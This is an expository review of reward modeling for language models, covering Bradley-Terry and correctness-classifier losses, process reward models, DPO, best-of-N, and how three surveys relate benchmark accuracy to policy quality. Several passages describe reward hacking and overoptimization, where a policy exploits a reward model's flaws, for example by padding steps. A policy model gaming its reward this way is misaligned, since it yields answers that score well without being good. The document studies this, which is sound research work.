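# Surveys of reward modeling for language models, from outcome to process reward models

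## Reward models, the policies they train, and how accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers use reward models to improve large language models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A pretrained model writes fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Developers usually address this by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model being adjusted the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several answers from a policy that is no longer being trained.

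Since 2025, several review papers have classified reward models and listed the benchmarks used to evaluate them. Most of those benchmarks measure how often a reward model's choice of the better response matches the label. But developers use reward models to train policies, and a reward model that matches the labels may not produce a good policy.

### Why use a learned scorer at all

Some tasks do not need a reward model. A program can compare the final number in a maths solution with an answer key, or run code against unit tests. A reward that comes from a fixed check like these, rather than from a learned scorer, is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the post-training of a family of open language models, gives the simplest form, in which the policy receives a fixed reward when the check passes and zero otherwise.

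Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customer prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%. One sample prompt is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Grading such a story takes human judgment rather than a unit test, but a training run needs far more grades than people can supply. OpenAI therefore had about 40 contractors rank responses, trained a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, and used that model to score responses from then on. Nobody had to define what makes a story good, because a reward model infers an overall notion of "goodness" from preference data (*Expected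 Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, 2026).

Fixed checks have limits even in mathematics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that they work only for problems with a known reference solution, and that most return a single pass-or-fail result at the end of a long chain of reasoning, which gives the policy little information about where it went wrong.

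A policy can learn to produce responses that a learned reward model scores highly even though they aren't good, a problem called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that learned reward models proved susceptible to it, so the Chinese lab DeepSeek left them out of the reasoning stage of R1's training. DeepSeek still used them elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a learned reward model for questions with no definite answer, such as creative writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, notes that R1's final training stage brought back learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

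### The Bradley-Terry loss

Preference data comes as triples: a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that a labeler preferred, and the response $y_l$ that the labeler rejected. The labels say which response won and nothing about by how much, so turning them into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses one from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets out the derivation. Suppose every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

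$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so write $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and call $r_i$ the reward. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between two rewards is thus the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

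Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this into a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all labelled pairs. Say the reward model gives the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.8. The difference is 1.2, the preference probability is $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, and the loss is $-\log 0.77 \approx 0.26$. Had the labeler chosen the other response, the same scores would imply a probability of only 0.23 for that choice and a loss of about 1.46. Equal scores always cost $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

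Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7.0 and 5.8. The difference is still 1.2, so the probability, the loss and the order of the two responses don't change. This holds for any constant, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A reward of 7.0 on one prompt and 2.0 on another therefore does not mean that the first response is better. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all rewards so that the demonstrations written by their labelers averaged zero.

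The scorer is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a small one that outputs a single number. The surveys call this a discriminative reward model. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one pool, the model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore fed in all the pairs from each prompt together.

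The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that every response to a prompt can be scored on a single scale, and it treats disagreement among labelers as noise. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

### Two meanings of "outcome reward model"

A different kind of scorer grew out of mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. No pairs come into it. If $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p_\theta$ is the predicted probability of correctness, the loss is the cross-entropy

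$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\big[c \log p_\theta(x,y) + (1-c)\log(1 - p_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, a correctness classifier has to get the level of its scores right as well as their order. Suppose its raw outputs are the scores from the earlier example, 2.0 for a correct solution and 0.8 for an incorrect one. The logistic function turns the first into a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. It turns the second into 0.69, which rates the incorrect solution as probably correct and gives a loss of 1.17, even though the pair is in the right order for Bradley-Terry training. Adding 5 to both outputs leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raises the classifier's loss on the incorrect solution to 5.8.

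Its labels are flawed because the final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged at the start.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) named this classifier an "outcome-supervised reward model", to distinguish it from one trained on labels for each step. Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier make a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), while Uesato and colleagues had theirs make one after every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the prediction at the final token as the score for the solution.

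Some surveys have since broadened the term "outcome reward model". *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) stays close to the original meaning, defining an outcome reward model as one that predicts the probability of a correct answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes models that "judge only final answers". But *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses the term for models that assess the "holistic quality of outputs", which includes a Bradley-Terry scorer of chat replies. Liu and colleagues use both the narrow and the broad meaning. Their formula is the correctness classifier's cross-entropy, but their list of benchmarks for outcome reward models includes RewardBench, whose preference pairs cover chat and safety as well as reasoning. Lambert notes the confusion and adds an intermediate case, a model trained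 with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. He still counts this as a Bradley-Terry model.

Under the broad definition, which is more convenient, an outcome reward model is a learned model that gives one score to a whole response, whether it learned from preferences or from correctness labels. Because this definition is broad, a finding about "outcome reward models" in one survey may not apply to the models that another survey calls by the same name.

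Neither a preference scorer nor a correctness classifier is a verifiable reward. The classifier is trained with an answer key but scores new solutions without one, so its predictions can be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction for single steps, between a learned verifier's prediction and a programmatic check that a step passes or fails. The term "reward model" is sometimes used for both learned models and fixed checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls its fixed checks a "rule-based" reward model, and Wu first adopts a definition broad enough to include them, then reserves the term for learned models in the rest of the survey.

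### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model doesn't change the policy. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions per problem and improved results roughly as much as making the language model thirty times larger would have. More samples helped up to about 400, after which results began to decline. This was an early example of overoptimization, where pushing the learned reward higher makes true quality fall.

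Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards what scored well. Left unchecked, this drives the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

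$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets its weight. For a single response with reward 2.0 that the policy has become ten times more likely to write, a $\beta$ of 0.1 subtracts $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$ and leaves 1.77. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

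This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by a factor $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two responses, initially equally likely, with rewards 2.0 and 0.8. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes the higher-scoring one 77% of the time, at $\beta = 0.5$ about 92%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. The policy depends on the size of the gap between the two rewards, whereas best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest.

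Data filtering lies between these two. Uesato and colleagues had the policy write 96 solutions to each training problem, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy on the selected solutions. They repeated this cycle several times. Wu lists a similar method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Both methods train the policy to produce directly what best-of-N would have picked.

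Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not change the best-of-N choice, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy under the penalized objective either. It also does not affect a filter that keeps the top response to each prompt. However, applying the same score threshold to all prompts is unsafe, because a Bradley-Terry reward model's zero point can differ from one prompt to the next.

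### Implicit, generative and process reward models

The exact solution can also run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two responses to that prompt. The remaining term, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is an implicit reward, a score computed from the ratio of the probabilities two language models assign to the same text. If the trained model assigns a response 20 times the probability that the starting model does, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward is about 0.30. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the policy directly on preference pairs. Their method, known as DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.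 Any policy trained this way can also score responses, although Zhong and colleagues note that implicit rewards generally do worse at scoring than explicit reward models.

A generative reward model writes a judgment or critique, and the score is read from that text. In many versions, according to Zheng and colleagues, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" rather than "no". A process reward model learns from step-level labels and scores each step of a response. To get one score for a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities.

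### Pairwise accuracy and policy quality

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Four invented pairs, each from a different prompt, illustrate what it measures.

| Pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference | Right order? | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes | 0.26 |
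| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | yes | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 4.0 | yes | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 | no | 0.85 |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average loss is 0.45. Adding 5 to both scores in pair 4 changes neither figure. Changing the score difference in pair 4 from −0.3 to −3.0 leaves accuracy at 75% but more than doubles the average loss, to 0.99. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so small and large errors count the same, as do pair 2, which is barely in order, and pair 3.

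A reward model's accuracy can look low without being bad, because labelers often disagree with one another. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time and of labelers outside it 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The agreement rate between labelers is a rough point of comparison, and a reward model's accuracy can exceed it. If each labeler independently sided with the majority view 84% of the time, any two would agree on about 73% of pairs, but a reward model that always predicted the majority view would score 84%.

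Policy quality is how good a policy's answers are by a standard independent of the reward model that trained the policy or selected its answers. Average reward is not a suitable measure, because training raises it whether or not the answers improve. Ouyang and colleagues used human raters, who preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. In mathematics, the usual standard is the answer key. Lightman and colleagues kept one policy fixed, let different reward models choose among its solutions, and counted how many chosen solutions had the right final answer. Any difference in the count therefore comes from the reward model, but the design tests only how well reward models select solutions, not how well they train policies.

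Policies with similar final-answer accuracy can also differ in how often their reasoning is correct. Uesato and colleagues compared a policy trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the first policy and 11.4% of those from the second. The annotators disagreed often enough to leave wide margins around both figures, but a reward model that seems useful when judged by final answers may not seem equally useful when judged by the reasoning.

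*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) describes the field as seeking reward models that align closely with the true objective and also make policies easier to optimize. Pairwise accuracy measures only alignment, and only on the pairs in the test set. It can also mislead. For example, suppose a policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the user receives the one the reward model ranks highest. A reward model that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five of the six pairs right (83%), but the user receives B. Another ranks them A, D, C, B and gets only three pairs right, yet the user receives A, the better response. Such cases may or may not average out over thousands of prompts. Testing whether higher pairwise accuracy leads to a better policy requires applying several reward models of different accuracy to the same starting policy.

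## The main surveys and what each says about accuracy and policy quality

Zhong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues published surveys of reward models between April 2025 and July 2026, drawing on many of the same papers. All three groups note that a reward model that does well on benchmarks can still lead to a poor policy, but only Liu and colleagues give figures for how closely benchmark scores track results in use.

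Zhong and colleagues wrote the broadest survey, partly for beginners. It covers collecting preferences from people or other language models, building a reward model, and using it to select fine-tuning data, train a policy, and rank or guide the policy's answers after training. It also discusses applications such as recommendation systems, text-to-video generation and robotics, but has only a short section on evaluation.

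Liu and colleagues' October 2025 survey covers only reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. It describes how reward models select or steer a policy's answers, filter synthetic training data and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A long analysis section addresses four practical questions: which kind of reward model to choose, how well reward models work on unfamiliar material, whether models that reason better also judge better, and whether the usual evaluation metrics reflect performance in use.

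Zheng and colleagues survey only process reward models. They organize the field as a loop in which developers generate step-level data, train a process reward model on it, use that model to improve a policy, and collect new data from the improved policy. They distinguish their survey from Zhong and colleagues' broad classification and from Yu and colleagues' survey, which they describe as covering reward design in deep reinforcement learning generally. They don't cite Liu and colleagues' survey, although it covers many of the same models and came out nine months before theirs appeared at the ACL conference.

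### How the surveys sort reward models

All three groups distinguish discriminative reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which write a judgment. They define "implicit" differently. Zhong and colleagues use it for rewards computed from a language model's probabilities, as in DPO, and treat these as a third type. Liu and colleagues use the same definition but classify these models as discriminative because they still output only a number. Zheng and colleagues use "implicit" for any process reward model that learns to score steps without step-level labels. One of their examples, FreePRM, guesses the labels for a solution's steps from whether its final answer was right, then trains on those guesses. This method doesn't require a ratio of probabilities, so Zhong and colleagues' remark that implicit rewards generally score responses less well than explicit ones does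 not cover FreePRM.

Zheng and colleagues' categories also overlap. A model is discriminative or generative depending on what it outputs, and implicit, in their sense, depending on what it learned from, so it can be both generative and implicit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some methods span several categories and say they discuss each one only under its primary aspect. But they discuss Process-Based Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which a language model grades its own reasoning, under both the generative and implicit headings.

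The surveys disagree about whether some models score steps or whole responses. GenRM, for example, verifies a mathematical solution by writing out a check and then taking its score from the probability of a word such as "yes". Zheng and colleagues list it as a generative process reward model. Liu and colleagues discuss it among generative outcome reward models, but elsewhere place it in a special class between discriminative and generative, because it writes text but its score is a probability. Under the definition used here, GenRM is an outcome reward model if it gives one score for the whole solution, even though the written check may go step by step.

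The surveys also classify training data for process reward models differently, which affects how to read a benchmark score. Zheng and colleagues sort the data by whether people, machines or a mixture of the two produced the labels. Liu and colleagues sort it by what the labels mean. Some labels record whether a step is correct, and others estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step. These two kinds of label can disagree, because a step may be valid algebra that leads nowhere, or contain an error that the policy usually corrects later. ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark for process reward models, tests whether a model can find the first incorrect step in a solution. That is slightly different from estimating the chance of success, so a low score may be weak evidence of how well a model trained on those estimates would pick promising solutions.

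Liu and colleagues also separate pointwise reward models, which score one response at a time, from pairwise ones, which compare two responses and pick the better one. Zhong and colleagues put pairwise models in a class of "custom classifiers", together with models that output several scores for one response. A pairwise model cannot score each answer in a batch separately, so finding the best of 32 responses takes 31 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 496 if every response is compared with every other.

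The surveys also compare types of reward model on different grounds. Zheng and colleagues rate rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and process reward models as low, moderate or high on six aspects: resource efficiency, granularity, resistance to reward hacking, generalization, interpretability and functionality. None of the six measures the quality of the resulting policy. The closest, functionality, covers how many ways a developer can use the reward, such as guiding a search or rewarding single steps. Liu and colleagues compare discriminative with generative models, and outcome with process models, mostly by tabulating how often the selected answer was correct. They took these figures from other papers and mark the ones they read off a chart.

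### Benchmark scores and results in use

In their section on benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues say that a reward model's errors can harm the final policy. They write that the most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a full policy with it and measure the policy's performance, but that this is very costly. They add that reward models are sensitive to changes in style, subject and format, so a single set of labelled pairs is too narrow a test.

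They also say that evaluation is hard for a less obvious reason. A reward model's results often depend on the policy trained with it, which makes the reward model difficult to assess independently. On this view, a good benchmark would remove the policy's influence. Liu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, because they found that the relative performance of process reward models changed when the policy changed. If that holds widely, no single ranking of reward models will suit every developer, and a benchmark that leaves out the policy will miss these differences.

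Zhong and colleagues describe the main benchmarks by what they contain. One benchmark, PPE, is a set of inexpensive tests whose creators ran a full training experiment to relate the tests to the resulting policies. Zhong and colleagues mention the experiment but not its result, so readers don't learn how strongly benchmark scores are related to policies. An appendix lists "downstream task correlation" as one aspect of evaluation, also without figures.

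Zhong and colleagues give their clearest warning in their discussion of training, where they apply the term overoptimization to reward models as well as policies. Developers can tune a reward model too closely to a narrow metric, such as accuracy on one static benchmark, and a policy trained with that model may then exploit its flaws. These are separate failures, since a policy can also exploit flaws in a reward model that nobody tuned to a benchmark. But Zhong and colleagues do identify a risk in treating accuracy as the goal, because developers who compete on a benchmark may improve their scores without improving anything else.

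Liu and colleagues supply the missing figures, mostly as Spearman rank correlations, which compare two rankings of the same items. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a developer ranks five reward models by accuracy, then ranks them again by the quality of the answers they select. If the models, from most to least accurate, come third, first, fourth, second and fifth in the second ranking, the correlation is 0.5. That is much better than no correlation, but a developer who chose the most accurate model would miss two that select better answers.

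Liu and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench and similar pairwise benchmarks had correlations of −0.4 to 0.4 with best-of-N results, compared with 0 to 0.7 for a newer benchmark, RMB. Both ranges come from the paper that introduced RMB, so the researchers were comparing their own benchmark with its rivals. For process reward models, Liu and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench scores and best-of-N results, from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by Zhang and colleagues.

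Only Liu and colleagues report the correlations, though the other two surveys cite some of the same papers. Zhong and colleagues cite the RMB paper for its 49 real-world scenarios and its discussion of defects in earlier benchmarks. They cite Zhang and colleagues for a finding about automatic step labels. Zheng and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for a way of filtering training data.

Liu and colleagues have no comparable figures for reinforcement learning and rely on individual findings. They report, for example, that training with a moderately accurate reward model sometimes produces a better policy than training with a more accurate one. They also cite work showing that reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores for the current policy's responses, can affect how fast and how well the policy learns.

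Liu and colleagues advise using measures closer to the real task, such as best-of-N scores. This is good advice for selecting answers, because a best-of-N score measures that use directly. It is less clearly right for training a policy, because the distances between the reward model's scores then matter too, and training changes the policy whose responses the reward model has to judge. Liu and colleagues do not say which measure to use for training, and in their conclusion they list finding an evaluation method that better matches real performance as an unsolved problem. They also point out that best-of-N scores reflect only the final answer, so a process reward model also needs a test of its step-level judgments.

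In the survey's opening summary, Liu and colleagues say that current practices "inadequately reflect" how useful reward models are, which is a broader claim than they make in their analysis. There, they report that ProcessBench scores correlate positively with results in their own experiment, but conclude that the scores alone are not enough to predict which model will do best. The evidence fits this narrower conclusion better. Correlations such as 0.52 suggest that a benchmark can help a developer discard poor reward models, even if it cannot reliably pick the best of the good ones.

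Liu and colleagues tested whether better reasoners make better judges by having several language models, including o3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, mark solutions to mathematics and coding problems as right or wrong. Models that solved more problems generally marked more accurately, although GPT-4o marked much better than its problem-solving would suggest. Liu and colleagues infer a cycle in which better reasoners become stronger reward models, which then train better reasoners. The experiment supports the first half of the cycle if accuracy is what makes a reward model strong. The second half also requires more accurate reward models to train better policies, which they themselves question in the next part of their analysis.

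The table puts the same questions to each survey.

| Question | Zhong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the gap between accuracy and policy quality? | Only in passing | Yes, as one of four lead questions | Yes, in an appendix |
| Does it report correlation figures? | No | Yes, from other papers | No |
| Does it run its own test of the gap? | No | Yes, on six process reward models | No |
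| Does it compare models by accuracy alone? | No, it gives no scores for models | In one table, of language models acting as judges | Yes, for 19 models |
| Does it recommend another measure? | No | Best-of-N scores | Tests on the policy's own output, calibration, and robustness to unfamiliar data |
| Does it state how it chose its papers? | No | Not in the main text | No |

### The "proxy-reward gap"

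In one appendix, Zheng and colleagues come closest to treating accuracy as the goal and also give one of the sharpest warnings against doing so. A table there lists the ProcessBench and PRMBench scores of 16 process reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as critics. PRMBench tests process reward models on several finer-grained kinds of error. The table does not report how well any of the models select answers or train a policy.

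ProcessBench and PRMBench give low scores to broadly the same process reward models, but they rank the best ones differently. Across all 16 models in the table, the rank correlation calculated from average ProcessBench scores and overall PRMBench scores is about 0.8. Among the seven that do best on ProcessBench, it is about −0.1, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern. ACTPRM-X has the highest ProcessBench average, at 76.0, compared with 65.8 for RetrievalPRM-7B, but RetrievalPRM-7B scores higher on PRMBench, at 68.9 to 66.7. A developer choosing the top model would therefore pick a different one depending on the benchmark, and which model produces the better policy is a separate question.

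Skywork-PRM-7B averages 42.1 on ProcessBench, far behind the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but the two are almost level on PRMBench, at 65.1 and 65.5. Liu and colleagues included both in their experiment, and the Skywork model came first in most of the tests of actual use.

Zheng and colleagues describe a "proxy-reward gap" between how researchers evaluate process reward models and how developers use them. They write that most benchmarks measure classification or ranking accuracy on a fixed set of solutions, but a model that does well on such a set may still "fail catastrophically" when used to guide a search or train a policy.

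Their explanation is easiest to follow for tree search, where the policy proposes several possible next steps, the process reward model scores the unfinished solutions, and the search continues only from those with high scores. Many of these unfinished solutions contain mistakes unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the reward model gives a flawed solution 0.9 and a sound one 0.7, a search that keeps only the top scorer discards the sound one, and a simple search never returns to it. Errors also accumulate. Suppose there is one sound line of reasoning, and the search keeps it 90% of the time at each of ten steps. If the errors are independent, it remains after all ten steps only about 35% of the time.

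Accuracy still matters, because by the same arithmetic, raising the figure for each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of survival to about 60%. But Zheng and colleagues give reason to doubt that accuracy on a benchmark's solutions predicts accuracy on the solutions a policy produces during a search.

Zheng and colleagues offer no measurements of the gap's size. The passage cites one paper as an example of a static benchmark and another as an example of search, but neither as evidence that a higher benchmark score failed to bring better results. They also call the gap "growing" without comparing earlier and later models. The correlation of 0.52, from a paper they had already cited, would have given the argument some empirical support.

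Zheng and colleagues recommend testing a process reward model on solutions from the policy it will guide and continually retraining it on the hardest errors that policy currently makes. They also recommend treating calibration and robustness to unfamiliar data as primary metrics. A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often steps are correct, so that about nine in ten steps scored at 0.9 are correct. Calibrated scores can show which steps are uncertain, and the system can then ask a person or run a tool instead of confidently continuing in the wrong direction.

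Testing on the policy's own solutions addresses the problem most directly, but it is much less convenient than using a static benchmark, which researchers label once and everyone can reuse. Each new policy produces new solutions, and someone has to label their steps too. Calibration is easier to add to an existing benchmark but cannot replace accuracy. If 70% of steps are correct, a reward model that scores every step 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Calibration measured on a static set also has the weakness that Zheng and colleagues set out to fix, because a model can be well calibrated on familiar solutions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

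In another passage in the appendix, Zheng and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" when a reward model learns from data generated or checked by a model similar to the policy. The two models may share misconceptions, so the reward model approves the policy's plausible mistakes. A benchmark with labels made this way would carry the same risk, because a reward model could score well by sharing the labels' errors.

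The main text covers little of this. In it, Zheng and colleagues write that selecting answers with process reward models "consistently improves final performance", and that these models are consistently better than outcome reward models at guiding a search. Their section on benchmarks describes the tests by subject and size but does not discuss whether they predict anything. They mention the gap briefly at the end of the discussion, in a list of topics covered in the appendix.

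### How reliable the descriptions are

Surveys of this kind summarize hundreds of papers in a sentence or two each, and some of the summaries are wrong. Zheng and colleagues say that Math-Shepherd, an early method for labelling reasoning steps automatically, validates the steps with "symbolic tools" and consistency checks. Liu and colleagues correctly list it among the methods that sample continuations from a step to estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A reader who relied on Zheng and colleagues would trust the labels too much, because a symbolic tool can establish that a calculation is valid, while sampling gives only an estimate, which a lucky guess or a later correction can distort.

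Zheng and colleagues also wrongly credit ThinkPRM, a generative process reward model, to two different papers. They cite Lee and colleagues' *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* in their sections on building and comparing reward models, and a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues about how to allocate computation at inference in their section on using them. Liu and colleagues cite the correct source, *Process Reward Models That Think* by Khalifa and colleagues, which is missing from Zheng and colleagues' bibliography. Zheng and colleagues make a similar mistake with ReasonRAG, a method for training agents that look up information. The citation beside its name leads to the paper on self-rewarding language models, while the paper about such agents is the next entry in the bibliography.

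Zheng and colleagues' comparison of reward types credits outcome reward models with a strength that belongs to checking answers against a key. This confusion is more serious than a wrong citation, which anyone who looks it up will notice. They rate outcome reward models as the most resistant to reward hacking because of "their reliance on ground-truth verification". An outcome reward model uses the ground truth only in training, so a policy can learn to exploit the mistakes in its predictions. Checking an answer against a key does rely on ground truth, but that is a rule-based reward, which Zheng and colleagues rate as the most open to exploitation when the rules are badly specified.

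To support their view that process reward models are easier to hack, Zheng and colleagues calculated how much text length varies in PRM800K, a dataset of human-labelled reasoning steps. They found a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions, and concluded that step-level signals are noisier and so easier to exploit by padding. The calculation does not show this, because it measures the length of the text, not the scores that a reward model gives it. It is also unclear what the second figure refers to. If step lengths varied independently, the total length of a ten-step solution would have a standard deviation of about 227 tokens, more than four times the reported figure. If 50.6 instead refers to the average step length in each solution, it should be smaller than 71.7 simply because averages vary less than the values that go into them.

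Zhong and colleagues make a smaller error that could trip up a beginner. Their appendix prints the Bradley-Terry formula with a sign reversed:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)}.$$

For rewards of 2.0 and 0.8, the first formula gives a 0.23 probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, instead of 0.77. The training objective just below it has the right sign, so the error is probably a typo, but code based on the first formula would train a reward model to prefer the worse response.

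### How the surveys chose their papers

In a systematic review, the reviewers state which databases they searched, which search terms they used and which studies they excluded. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues do this in their surveys, nor do Liu and colleagues in the main text of theirs. Zheng and colleagues say that their summaries of benchmarks and applications are selective, and that they can't guarantee they included every dataset. They and Zhong and colleagues both maintain online lists of papers, which help readers find newer work but don't explain how the teams chose the papers in their surveys.

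Not stating how papers were found is a minor fault in a list of methods, since omitting one method does not invalidate the others. It matters more when a survey draws a conclusion from the balance of the evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to performance, based on a handful of papers and one experiment with six reward models. Researchers are more likely to write a paper about a benchmark's surprising failure than about one that worked as expected. Without a stated search, a reader cannot tell whether Liu and colleagues looked for studies that found a close relationship between accuracy and policy quality, or how many such studies exist.

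## The case for benchmark accuracy as the measure of a reward model

Researchers who build reward model benchmarks don't deny that the policy is what matters in the end. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the quality of the resulting policy the "ultimate test" of a reward model. It introduces the PPE benchmark because running that test for every candidate is "prohibitively expensive". Other benchmark builders add that a policy's score is hard to trace back to the reward model, and that a fixed test set can reveal faults that the policy's score hides.

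### Cost, isolation and diagnosis

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the computing time needed to train a policy with a reward model and to score a reward model on the benchmark. Each training run with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, took two days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), or 768 GPU-hours. Scoring about 160 models on the benchmark took about 30 GPU-hours in total, or about 11 GPU-minutes per model. One training run therefore used as much GPU time as about 4,000 benchmark tests.

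Benchmark tests take little compute, which makes larger experiments possible. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with eight billion parameters each, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. They found, for example, that a second pass through the data sometimes helps, although developers usually stop after one. Training a policy with each of these reward models would have taken about 92,000 GPU-hours, while the whole project used 55,000.

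Best-of-N takes less compute than training, but on open-ended tasks someone still has to judge the selected answers. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *RMB* that developers must pay for new judgments whenever the reward model or the policy changes. Developers pay for a labelled test set only once and can then reuse it.

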